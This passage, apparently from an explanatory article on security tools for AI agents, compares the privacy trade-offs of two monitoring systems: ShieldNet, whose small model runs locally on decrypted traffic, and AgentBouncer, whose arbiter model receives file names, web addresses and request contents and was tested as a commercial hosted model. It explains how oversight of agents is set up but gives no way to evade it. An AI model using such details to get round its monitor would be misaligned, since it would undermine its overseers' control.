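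Privacy also depends on where the model runs. ShieldNet's model is small enough to run on one graphics card, so the decrypted traffic can stay on the user's own machine. AgentBouncer's arbiter receives file names, web addresses and the content of web requests, and in the tests it was a commercial model running on its provider's computers. Joos and Pradel point out that anyone using a commercial agent already sends private data to such a provider, and that a firm can run an open model as the arbiter instead.
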